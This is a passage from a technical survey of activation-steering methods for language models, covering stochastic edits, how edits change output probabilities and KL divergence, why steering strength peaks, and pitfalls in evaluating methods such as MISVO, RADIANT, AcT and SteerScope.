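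FLAS is a much larger intervention than the maps in earlier sections. Its network has 98 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B and 255 million for Gemma-2-9B, and training ran for up to 80,000 steps. Judging by parameter counts, three passes through the network increase the computation per token by roughly a tenth.

### Adding randomness to the edit

Every edit so far sends a given activation to one definite place. Chunyuan Deng, Ruidi Chang and Hanjie Chen (2025), in *Learning Distribution-wise Control in Representation Space for Language Models*, learn a region instead. They start from representation fine-tuning, which trains a small edit to the activations on a task such as arithmetic. Their version learns a centre $m(h)$ and a spread $s(h)$ for each activation, and draws the edited value at random:

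$$T(h)=m(h)+s(h)\odot\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. The noise $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the learned functions, so gradient descent can adjust both of them.

Randomness is wasteful in terms of transport. Suppose a coordinate has the same mean in the source and the target, but a standard deviation of 1 in the source and 2 in the target. Doubling each value's deviation from the mean matches the target with a mean squared distance of 1. Adding independent noise with a variance of 3 also matches it, but the mean squared distance is 3 and the noise hides some of the information in the original value.

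The benefit has to come from training. For a small spread $s$ in one coordinate, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb E\,L(m+s\varepsilon)\approx L(m)+\tfrac12 s^2L''(m).$$

The second term is large where the loss curves steeply upwards, so training favours edits that still work when the activation differs slightly from the intended one. Such edits should work better on unfamiliar inputs.

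Deng and colleagues compared random with ordinary edits on eight commonsense reasoning benchmarks and seven arithmetic benchmarks, and the random edits did better overall. They worked well in early layers, where larger learned spreads correlated with better performance. By the formula above, training shrinks the spread wherever small errors do a lot of harm, so a large spread may only indicate a layer where small errors do little harm. The correlation therefore doesn't show that more noise would help.

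## From edited activations to output probabilities

A steering map changes activations in order to change the text the model generates. This connection is easiest to follow for an edit to the last hidden vector, if we ignore the final normalisation at first.

### Adding a vector at the last layer

Let $u_v$ be the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $v$, also called its output vector. The token's logit is $u_v^\top h$, so adding a vector $d$ to $h$ changes it by $u_v^\top d$. After the softmax,

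$$p'(v)=\frac{p(v)\,e^{u_v^\top d}}{\sum_w p(w)\,e^{u_w^\top d}} .$$

The edit multiplies each token's probability by a factor of its own, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one again. The total cancels when we compare two tokens:

$$\log\frac{p'(v)}{p'(w)}=\log\frac{p(v)}{p(w)}+(u_v-u_w)^\top d .$$

The ratio $p(v)/p(w)$ is the odds of $v$ against $w$. Adding a steering vector at this point changes the log of these odds by the same amount in every context, so it has the same effect as adding a fixed number to each token's logit.

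The change in probability still depends on the context. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of an insult, against all other tokens together, by 2. An insult that had a probability of 50% falls to 12%, but one that had a probability of 99% falls only to 93%.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the same rule for whole concepts. If the model represents a concept as a direction, and a linear probe along that direction gives the concept's log-odds, the log-odds rise in proportion to the steering strength. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve. For example, if a concept starts at 1% and each unit of strength adds 1 to its log-odds, it reaches 7% at a strength of 2, 36% at 4 and 80% at 6. A researcher who samples a few dozen texts at each strength might see almost no change at first and then a sudden jump.

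### How far the distribution moves

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the edit shifts their logits by −1, 0 and 1. Exponentiating the shifts gives factors of 0.368, 1 and 2.718, and multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives 0.184, 0.3 and 0.544. These add up to 1.028, and dividing by that total gives the new probabilities, 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

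KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. With $\delta_v$ for the logit shift of token $v$, the divergence from the old distribution to the new one is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p')=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}=\log\sum_v p(v)e^{\delta_v}-\sum_v p(v)\,\delta_v .$$

Here it is $0.027+0.3=0.327$. For small shifts, it is approximately half the variance of the shifts under the old probabilities. The mean shift is −0.3 and the variance is 0.61, so the approximation gives 0.305. The table shows what happens when we multiply all three shifts by a strength:

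| Strength | First token | Second token | Third token | KL divergence | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.327 | 0.305 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.213 | 1.220 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 3.618 | 4.880 |

The variance explains why the length of a steering vector poorly predicts its effect. A vector that raises every logit by the same amount leaves the output probabilities unchanged, however long it is. An edit also has little effect when the model is almost certain of the next token, because the variance under such a distribution is close to zero.

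Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use this approximation to limit the side effects of steering. They measure KL in the opposite direction, from the new distribution to the old, which in the example gives 0.323. For small edits, both directions have the same approximation, $\tfrac12 u^\top F u$, where $u$ is the steering vector and

$$F=W_U^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W_U .$$

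Their method, MISVO, samples several responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward function, and adjusts a separate steering vector for each position to raise the reward. It subtracts a penalty based on $F$, averaged over texts from the unedited model. Unlike the squared distance in optimal transport, this penalty depends on the direction of the edit.

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on preference and programming tasks with four models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters. MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven settings, and its responses were about as diverse and coherent as those from sampling many responses and keeping the best. But the reward is for the best response found during the search, so it doesn't measure how good a typical steered response is.

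### Affine maps adapt to the context

An affine map $T(h)=Ah+b$ moves an activation by $(A-I)h+b$, so the log-odds of two tokens change by

$$(u_v-u_w)^\top\big((A-I)h+b\big).$$

The change in the logits depends on $h$, and therefore on the prompt. We can write the new logits as $W_U(Ah+b)=(W_UA)h+W_Ub$. Here $b$ raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount, while $A$ in effect gives every token a new output vector.

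In the earlier two-dimensional example, the covariance map multiplies the activation by a matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$ and then adds $(3,1)$. Suppose the output vectors of two tokens differ by $(0.2,\,0)$.

| Source activation | Odds after the mean shift | Odds after matching mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | × 1.8 | × 1.8 |
| (1, 2) | × 1.8 | × 3.3 |
| (1, −2) | × 1.8 | × 1.5 |
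| (−1, −4) | × 1.8 | × 0.67 |

The covariance map raises the odds in three of these contexts and lowers them in the fourth. This flexibility could be useful, since a word may be toxic in one sentence and harmless in another. But the map's matrix comes from the covariances of the two clouds, so it isn't guaranteed to raise the odds in the contexts where that would help.

### Final normalisation

In a model such as Llama, the final normalisation divides the last hidden vector by its root-mean-square size, $r(h)$. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its learned scales and $\hat h$ is $h$ scaled to length 1, a small edit $d$ changes the logit of token $v$ by about

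$$\frac{1}{r(h)}\;u_v^\top D\,\big(d-(\hat h^\top d)\,\hat h\big).$$

The part of $d$ that points along $h$ drops out because the normalisation removes changes in length. Because the normalisation also divides by $r(h)$, the same steering vector has half the effect on an activation twice as long. So with normalisation, even a constant shift changes the log-odds by different amounts in different contexts.

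As the strength $\alpha$ grows, the direction of $h+\alpha v$ turns towards $v$, and the logits approach those the model would compute from $v$ alone. Increasing an already large $\alpha$ therefore has little further effect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that this also holds for edits to the running sum at an earlier layer. The remaining blocks normalise their inputs, so their contributions stay bounded while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. In the limit, the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt.

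Normalisation can also make a token's logit rise and then fall. For example, suppose $h$ points east, $v$ points north, and a token's output vector points north-east. As the strength increases, the sum turns from east towards north. The token's logit peaks when the sum points north-east, then declines.

### Earlier layers and earlier tokens

For an edit at an earlier layer, let $\mathcal F$ be the function that computes the logits from the activation at that layer. If the edit is small,

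$$\mathcal F(h+d)\approx\mathcal F(h)+J(h)\,d ,$$

where the matrix $J(h)$ contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Doubling a very small edit therefore doubles the logit shifts, and half their variance again approximates the KL divergence. But $J(h)$ differs from prompt to prompt, so the same vector can favour different tokens after different prompts.

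The approximation breaks down for larger edits, which can switch on units in the feed-forward blocks or move an attention head's weight from one word to another. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) bounds the KL divergence using both $J$ and the second derivatives, which measure how quickly $J$ changes.

Edits at earlier tokens also affect the next prediction through attention. They change the vectors that an attention head averages, and usually the weights it gives them. During generation, the model stores these vectors and reuses them at every later step, so turning the steering off halfway through a text doesn't fully remove its effect. An edit to the last hidden vector doesn't persist this way, because no attention block follows it.

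Edits at different layers can have similar average effects. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) steered Llama3.1-8B-It at one layer at a time and recorded the change in the hidden vector after the last layer, averaged over many texts. The average changes pointed in similar directions for all layers except the last, where the effect was clearly different. These averages don't show how much the change varies from one prompt to the next.

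The last-layer vector for another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was most similar to the output vectors of tokens such as "To", "So" and "For". This is consistent with the algebra, since a last-layer shift can only favour some tokens over others. The shift might still improve a model's reasoning if the favoured tokens are good ways to begin a solution.

### Why strength can have a peak

In the three-token example, the second token's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.322 at a strength of about 0.46 and then falls towards zero. A token gains probability as long as its logit shift is larger than the average shift, weighted by the current probabilities. As the strength grows, tokens with large shifts take up more of the probability, which raises the average. More tokens' shifts then fall below the average, until only the tokens with the largest shift keep gaining probability.

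Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this for difference-of-means vectors in a simplified model. Each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. The model has a freely chosen vector for every context and a matrix that turns the vector into logits, and it has learned the true next-token probabilities perfectly. Its logits are therefore log probabilities plus a constant, and the steering vector shifts the logit of token $z$ by

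$$M(z)=\frac1q\sum_{i\in P}\log p(z\mid c_i)-\frac1q\sum_{i\in N}\log p(z\mid c_i),$$

up to a constant that is the same for all tokens. Here $P$ contains $q$ contexts with the concept and $N$ contains $q$ contexts without it. Every token whose shift is neither the largest nor the smallest has a single peak. Tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens that belong to it.

In this model, the total probability of the concept keeps rising as the strength increases, following a roughly S-shaped curve, even while most of the concept's individual words lose probability to the few with the largest shift. This suggests a useful middle range of strengths, where the concept is common but the text isn't yet repetitive.

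They tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a small GPT model to models with several billion parameters. For each of 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics, a language model wrote 500 texts that expressed it. The steering vector was the average activation on these texts minus the average on texts that expressed the opposite concept or were written without a prompt.

The plots for "evil" show the eight tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200. Most of them rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. For "joy", the most probable tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". Under the theory, the tokens with the largest $M(z)$ should become the most probable. This was true for edits at the final layer, but generally not for edits in middle layers.

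To measure how often a concept appeared, the researchers sampled 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a judge model label them. The curves of frequency against strength were mostly S-shaped. At some strengths, punctuation such as a full stop became the most probable token and the text degenerated. The concept can then become less common even though its own words have gained probability, which may partly explain why the football concept became rarer at high strengths in Rodríguez and colleagues' tests.

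Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. In their simplified model, a small edit raises it by

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j\pi_j\operatorname{Var}_j\big(M(Z)\big),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of context $j$ in the data and $\operatorname{Var}_j$ is the variance of the shifts in that context. This is half the variance again, for a simple reason. When the old probabilities are exactly right, the increase in cross-entropy equals the average KL divergence from old to new.

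They conclude that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall. The proof assumes that the model is perfect to begin with, so any change must do harm. A real model makes mistakes, so a small edit could improve its predictions on some texts. But for every model they tested, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction. At high strengths it levelled off, as expected once the output no longer depends on the prompt.

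### What matching the activations implies for the output

Suppose a map at the last layer carries the source distribution $P$ exactly onto the target distribution $Q$. The average of any function of the activation is then the same for both, including the softmax probabilities:

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\big[\operatorname{softmax}(W_U\,T(h))\big]=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\big[\operatorname{softmax}(W_U\,h)\big].$$

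So if an insult has an average probability of 0.1% after harmless texts, it has the same average probability after the edited toxic texts. This still holds if both softmaxes include the final normalisation.

This doesn't determine the output probabilities for any single prompt. Suppose half of the target activations give "nurse" a probability of 90% and "mechanic" 10%, and the other half give the reverse. A map could send the activation for a hospital prompt to one that gives "mechanic" 90%, and the activation for a garage prompt to one that gives "nurse" 90%. The average probabilities would still match. Choosing the map with the least movement makes such a swap less likely if prompts with similar meanings lie close together, but doesn't rule it out.

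Matching only the mean and covariance doesn't guarantee that the output distributions match, either in each context or on average. Suppose there are two tokens, and the target log-odds of the first are −2 in half of the contexts and 2 in the other half. Its average probability is 50%. If the edited log-odds are −1 in 80% of contexts and 4 in the other 20%, the mean is still 0 and the variance is still 4, but the average probability is 41% because the softmax isn't linear.

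Matching each neuron separately guarantees even less, because the spread of a logit also depends on the correlations between neurons.

At earlier layers, even an exact match between activation distributions at one position doesn't guarantee the same output probabilities, because the remaining layers also use the activations of earlier tokens. Two sets of texts could have the same distribution at every position but differ in which activations occur together in a text, and the output depends on that combination.

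### From one token to a whole text

A small change at each step can have a larger effect over a whole text, because the model's output becomes part of its later input. Suppose a sentence contains an insult with probability 50% if the previous sentence had one, and 10% if it didn't. In the long run, 16.7% of sentences contain an insult. An edit that lowers the log-odds of an insult by 1 in both cases reduces the two probabilities to 27% and 3.9%. If the preceding sentences stayed the same, the share of sentences with an insult would fall to 7.8%. But the edit also makes insults less common in the preceding sentences, so the long-run share falls to 5.1%.

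Damage can build up in the same way. If an edit causes the model to output a strange word, the model computes its next activation from text that includes that word. The data used to fit the map may not have included activations like this one, so the next edit may be worse.

Entesari and colleagues give the exact rule for KL divergence. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{steered}\,\Vert\,\text{original})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{y_{<t}\sim\text{steered}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p'(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

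The average is over openings $y_{<t}$ that the steered model wrote. If the divergence is 0.07 at every step, it adds up to 7 over 100 tokens. The steered model then gives its own texts, on a geometric average, about 1,100 times the probability that the original model gives them. So an edit that hardly changes the probabilities of the next token can make whole texts very different from what the original model would have written.

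Changing the edit at one step affects this sum by changing both the divergence at that step and the openings for all later steps. MISVO's penalty leaves out the second effect, which would be hard to estimate from samples. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for texts of a fixed length, the resulting error in the gradient shrinks with the square of the steering size, but this doesn't guarantee that the error is small for large edits.

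### Fitting on one token and editing them all

Singh and colleagues fitted their maps on the last tokens of comments. At best, such a map makes the average prediction at the end of a toxic comment match the one at the end of a harmless comment. At that point, the text often ends or a new sentence begins. A match there is little evidence of a match at the fifth word of a sentence, where the model also applies the map.

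The same mismatch appears in newer work. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computes a steering vector from activations where the response begins but adds it at every token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fits a classifier on activations averaged over a whole response but edits activations at single tokens.

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) addresses part of the problem by choosing a new strength for every token. It uses the largest strength that keeps the edited activation within the usual range of the target activations, taking their covariance into account. If no strength brings the activation into that range, it uses the one that brings it closest. This prevents overshooting, but it only helps if the range is accurate for the tokens being edited.

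### Measured changes in the output distribution

RADIANT, which edits attention heads whose probes classify an answer as untruthful, is one of the few methods here with published KL figures. For both RADIANT and ITI, Nguyen and colleagues measured cross-entropy and the KL divergence between next-token predictions with and without steering.

| Model | Cross-entropy, no edit | Cross-entropy, ITI | Cross-entropy, RADIANT | KL, ITI | KL, RADIANT |
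|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 2.13 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.38 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 2.31 | 2.32 | 2.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Alpaca | 2.81 | 2.88 | 2.81 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Vicuna | 2.67 | 2.77 | 2.73 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.80 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

RADIANT's KL divergence is clearly lower than ITI's only on Llama3-8B, although the main text describes consistent improvements over competing methods. It is fairer to say that RADIANT gives more truthful answers for a similar change in the output distribution. Full fine-tuning of GPT-2 large changed the distribution much more, with a KL divergence of 0.46 and a cross-entropy of 3.27.

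The two measures don't always rise by similar amounts. On Llama-7B, cross-entropy rose by 0.06 and KL was 0.07. They should be this close when a model's original predictions were about right. On Llama2-chat-13B, cross-entropy rose by only 0.04 although KL was 0.18, and on Alpaca cross-entropy didn't rise. Both models had further training to follow instructions, which may have made them worse at predicting ordinary text. If so, a large change in their predictions needn't make those predictions less accurate.

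Few-shot prompting has a KL of 0.00 in these results, although it changes the model's answers a good deal. Presumably the measurement leaves out the worked examples in the prompt. Such KL figures can show which of two edits changes the output more, but not whether an edit changes it more than a prompt does.

On Llama-7B, the KL divergence rose from 0.01 to 0.04, 0.07 and 0.18 as RADIANT's safety margin $\Gamma$, which acts like a strength, increased from 5 to 10, 15 and 20. The variance formula predicts growth with the square of the strength, and these figures roughly match it, though they are too rounded for a close check. Between margins of 15 and 20, the KL divergence more than doubled while the combined score for truthful and informative answers fell.

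### Comparing directions at equal KL

One steering direction can look better than another just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoid this by finding the strength at which each direction changes the model's predictions after neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same KL divergence. They then measure how well the direction steers at that strength. They scale each edit by the length of the activation, which offsets some of the dilution from normalisation.

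The directions tested ranged from the difference of means to a direction that separates the two classes more sharply by adjusting for the covariance within each class. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. For sentiment, a direction in between steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. That gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for fitting and steering were of the same kind.

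Sadeghi and Becker point out that directions with equal KL on Wikipedia sentences may disrupt other text by different amounts. A direction could have little effect on encyclopaedia text and still badly damage conversations.

They also steered the models towards answering "I don't know" to 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. To find out how sure a model was, they collected its most probable answer and five random samples. If all six answers were wrong, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples matched the most probable answer, and confident when at least four did. Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points more often on confident ones.

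This may be because, by the algebra for the last layer, the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 50% much more than one near 99%. If so, a fixed steering vector will be least effective on the mistakes a model is most confident about. Steering also rarely corrected a wrong answer, even when one of the random samples had been correct.

### Fitting an edit to the output

Like FLAS, some other methods train on the model's output instead of a set of target activations. In an early example, *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) learned how much to strengthen or weaken existing activations in GPT-2 models. Given "Rome is in", the edit should make the model prefer "France" to "Italy" at one setting and the reverse at the opposite setting.

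Training pushed the difference between the two answers' logits past a chosen margin and penalised KL divergence from the original distribution, to protect unrelated tokens. Because the KL penalty covers the whole distribution, including the two answers, it also works against the intended change. Another penalty favoured edits in only a few places. In GPT2-XL, scaling the activation at each layer and position of a 19-token prompt takes 912 numbers, whereas a separate steering vector for each takes about 1.46 million. Scaling was about as effective as the vectors on two simple tasks.

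Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use output distributions to combine several behaviours. They first train a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, for each behaviour. If $p_0$ is the original distribution and $p_k$ is the distribution with adapter $k$, their target at strengths $s_1,\dots,s_n$ is

$$\log q_s(v)=\log p_0(v)+\sum_k s_k\big(\log p_k(v)-\log p_0(v)\big)+\text{constant}.$$

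This is the reweighting rule from the start of the section, with each adapter's change in log probability as the logit shift. If an adapter changes the probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the target at half strength is (0.325, 0.322, 0.353), as in the table. With several adapters, their shifts are added together.

Kunda and colleagues then train correction terms so that the model with the combined adapters comes close to this target in KL divergence. They derive the steering vectors afterwards by calculating, for each behaviour, how a layer's activations start to change as the adapter's strength rises from zero, and averaging this over many prompts. Each steering vector is therefore a linear approximation to what an adapter does. The approximation is good if the activations change almost in proportion to the strength and in nearly the same way for every prompt. A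 second stage of fitting adjusts the correction terms so that the adapters come closer to meeting both conditions.

The experiments covered three writing styles: heavy use of analogies, answers in bullet points, and archaic language. Each method steered three models at a single layer, with every combination of the styles switched on or off. The scores show how often a classifier found a style that was switched on.

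| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-4-E2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order steering, with correction terms | 64.7% | 42.5% | 32.0% | 46.4% |
| First-order steering, adapters simply added | 55.4% | 40.7% | 31.8% | 42.6% |
| Linear-AcT | 25.4% | 34.3% | 31.3% | 30.3% |
| CAA | 24.5% | 31.6% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| ODESteer | 9.0% | 39.2% | 21.3% | 23.2% |

Most of the lead comes from Qwen. On Gemma, first-order steering was less than one point ahead of Linear-AcT, and the correction terms added almost nothing. The combined adapters reached 79.9% on average when applied throughout the model, so converting them to vectors at one layer loses much of their effect. The scores also measure only the style of the finished text, and a model can write in bullet points without matching the token probabilities that the formula prescribes.

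## Testing effect and damage

Testing a steering method involves checking whether the edited activations match the target distribution on new texts, whether the model's behaviour changes as intended, and what else changes. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, an edit can reduce toxicity without bringing the activations close to the target. The model can also produce the wrong text even when its activations have the right distribution.

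### Matching on new texts

A map usually appears to work best on the texts used to fit it. When there are more coordinates than texts, a covariance map can reproduce the fitting sample's mean and covariance almost exactly, including its noise. A fair test therefore runs new source texts through the edited model and new target texts through the unedited one. FlowSteer's published distances don't meet this standard.

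The Wasserstein distance between the two new sets of activations is a natural measure, but it needs a baseline. Suppose activations have 2,304 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. Two draws from this distribution are about 68 units apart, and even the nearest of 500 draws is about 65 units away. The measured distance between two samples of 500 is therefore around 66, although the true distance is zero. A real difference of 5 units between the means would add only about 0.2 to the measured distance. The researcher can get a baseline by splitting the set of target texts in half and measuring the distance between the two halves' activations.

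Measuring the distance along one direction at a time is more sensitive. AcT and LinEAS already minimise this distance along each coordinate, so testing them on coordinates alone would miss any errors in the correlations. In the earlier example with an upright and a slanted ellipse, rescaling makes the variance of each coordinate exactly match the target's. But along the diagonal that slopes down to the right, the edited cloud has a standard deviation of 2.5, compared with 0.7 for the target. A check along many random directions would find this mismatch.

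A classifier can look for any kind of difference between edited and target activations. The researcher trains a small neural network to tell them apart, using some of the new texts, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The network has to be nonlinear, because most linear probes fail once the means match. If both classes are equally large, the best possible classifier scores 50% only when the distributions are identical.

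If a network can tell edited activations from target activations with 60% accuracy on many texts, the two distributions differ. An accuracy of 50% is harder to interpret, since the network may be too small or have seen too few examples. Training the same network on the easier task of separating unedited source activations from target activations tests for this. If it fails at that task too, its failure on the edited activations is only weak evidence that the distributions match.

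### When a good score misleads

A test of behaviour should have the edited model write freely in response to prompts that were not used for fitting or tuning. The score for that text can still be misleading, most obviously when the text no longer makes sense. Rodríguez and colleagues discounted the toxicity scores of CAA and ReFT for this reason, noting that "random sentences are not toxic". With CAA at every layer, Gemma2-2B gave toxic answers to only 2.4% of the TET prompts. That was a lower share than with LinEAS or even for the model trained on the scorer, but MMLU accuracy fell almost to chance.

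The tools used to score outputs also change or shut down. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Singh and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Dalili and colleagues all used it to measure toxicity, so nobody will be able to score new methods the same way from 2027.

OpenAI has already withdrawn the GPT-3 models that served as judges for TruthfulQA. Nguyen and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 for most of their models and GPT-4 for Mistral and Qwen, so the scores in their paper come from two different judges. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) used only the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because the original judges were no longer available. If researchers published the generated texts, others could score old and new methods with the same judge.

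Multiple-choice scores are easier to reproduce, but they measure a different ability. Nguyen and colleagues' results for few-shot prompting show how far the two can diverge:

| | MC1, no examples | MC1, few-shot | True answers, no examples | True answers, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 27.1% | 35.1% | 51.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 30.4% | 35.7% | 44.2% | 39.8% |

Both models got better at recognising the true option but wrote fewer true answers of their own. Each model's combined score for truth and informativeness still rose by three to four points, because the answers became more informative.

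Higher scores on multiple-choice tests can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher computes a steering vector from questions where "A" always means "acceptable". The vector might make the model favour acceptable behaviour, or just the letter A. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) separates these effects by changing which answer identifier stands for which meaning after computing the vector, then comparing how strongly steering favours the old identifiers and the intended meanings.

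### Choosing settings on the test

Trying many strengths and layers and reporting the best result makes a method look better than it is. Suppose ten settings all have a true toxicity rate of 1%, and a researcher tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 continuations. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 0.55% by chance. Methods with more settings to try are more likely to produce a lucky result like this.

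The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. Nguyen and colleagues describe such a search, with separate questions for validation. In their LinEAS tests, Rodríguez and colleagues reported the best type of layer for each method. For ITI-C, they also reported the best overall strength from a small search. They don't mention using separate prompts to make these choices.

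Reporting how a method performs without tuning is also helpful. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) proposes CCS, a method with two main settings. With both tuned, CCS beat every other steering method in all 12 of the paper's tests. It did so in 11 with one setting fixed and in 10 with both fixed, so few of its wins depended on tuning. The researchers also had people rate some of the outputs, in addition to using a judge model.

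### Comparing methods at equal damage

Strengths aren't comparable between methods, so comparing two methods at their default strengths may only show which default is stronger. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of toxic continuations and the rise in perplexity:

| | Weak edit | Medium edit | Strong edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 3.0%, +0.2 | 2.0%, +0.6 | 1.0%, +2.0 |
| Method B | 2.5%, +0.2 | 1.5%, +0.6 | 0.7%, +2.0 |

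Method B leaves less toxicity at each level of damage. But if A's default is the strong edit and B's is the medium one, a paper that reports only the defaults will make A look better, with 1.0% toxicity against B's 1.5%. Plotting toxicity against damage over a range of strengths avoids this mistake. Matching the edits by KL divergence, as Sadeghi and Becker did, does much the same.

Methods should also be compared using the same amount of data. Estimating a full covariance matrix takes many more texts than estimating a mean shift, so the methods' ranking with 32 texts may not hold with 1,000.

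Repeated runs help show which differences are likely to be real. Rodríguez and colleagues tested LinEAS over four runs and averaged the results. On Qwen-1.5B, LinEAS left 1.07% of continuations toxic and Linear-AcT left 1.50%, but the standard deviations were 0.46 and 0.35 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The gap on Gemma2-2B is much more convincing, at 0.87 points with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.32. For ReFT on DeepSeek-7B, MMLU accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points, so a single run could have shown either mild or severe damage.

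Tests should compare reshaping activations with prompting and fine-tuning, because most people would otherwise use those. The prompt must be a serious attempt, and the model must be able to follow it. Rodríguez and colleagues used a one-line request for non-toxic text that often had the opposite effect, so outperforming it was weak evidence for their method.

### A broad test of side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison of this kind. Its test suite, SteerScope, covers 19 activation-steering methods, two forms of prompting and two forms of fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. The researchers trained every method on this data, but limited full fine-tuning to 20 concepts to save computation.

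Most papers on distribution matching measure damage with perplexity and MMLU. SteerScope also tests language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). An edit meant to change a model's writing style could also make it refuse fewer dangerous requests, which neither perplexity nor MMLU would show. Yang and colleagues ran the tests that need less compute on all the concepts and the others on 50.

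On both models, any steering method that made the model express the concepts more strongly than a good prompt did also caused more damage overall. A language model wrote a short prompt for each concept. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, learns a steering direction and a strength that varies by token. On the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect tests. An average can hide a serious loss on a single test, and weighting the tests differently could change the ranking.

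The prompt also beat FLAS on this criterion, although Jin and colleagues had found FLAS better than prompting on AxBench. The two results are compatible because the AxBench score covers only the concept, the instruction and fluency. However, prompting has no adjustable strength setting, and Yang and colleagues see steering as mainly useful for producing stronger effects, with more damage.

Methods that learned their edits by optimisation tended to have better trade-offs than those that computed them directly from activations. When Yang and colleagues prompted the models in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept often still appeared, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. For this test they used one strength per method, chosen on the same English prompts that served as the reference, which they acknowledge may make the results somewhat optimistic.

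These findings contrast with the survey by Wehner and colleagues, who concluded that steering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning and does little harm to a model's abilities. Their conclusion draws on comparisons in many separate papers, and researchers who propose a steering method have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the prompt they compare it with. This could explain part of the difference.

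### Outside tests of the fitted maps

SteerScope doesn't include AcT, LinEAS or MiMiC (Singh and colleagues' covariance map). The outside comparisons that include some of these methods come from researchers proposing a rival method, so they call for some caution.

Jin and colleagues reproduced AcT for their AxBench tests. LoReFT, a version of ReFT, learns an edit in a few dimensions.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
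|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| AcT, all layers | 0.187 | 0.161 |
| AcT, layer 20 | 0.144 | 0.270 |

AcT scored about a quarter as much as prompting on both models, even with the better choice of layers for each. Its rescaling of each neuron had no clear benefit, since the difference of means scored about the same as AcT on the smaller model and higher on the larger one. The table isn't a fair test of data efficiency. AxBench is also more demanding than the earlier toxicity tests, since a detoxified model only has to avoid certain kinds of text.

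AcT looks better in the contrastive covariance paper, whose 12 tests included truthfulness, personality, emotion and AxBench. Linear-AcT came close to CCS on several tests, but CCS did better on all 12 by adding one vector at one layer, while Linear-AcT edited several layers. Choosing a good direction can therefore matter more than adjusting the spread of each neuron.

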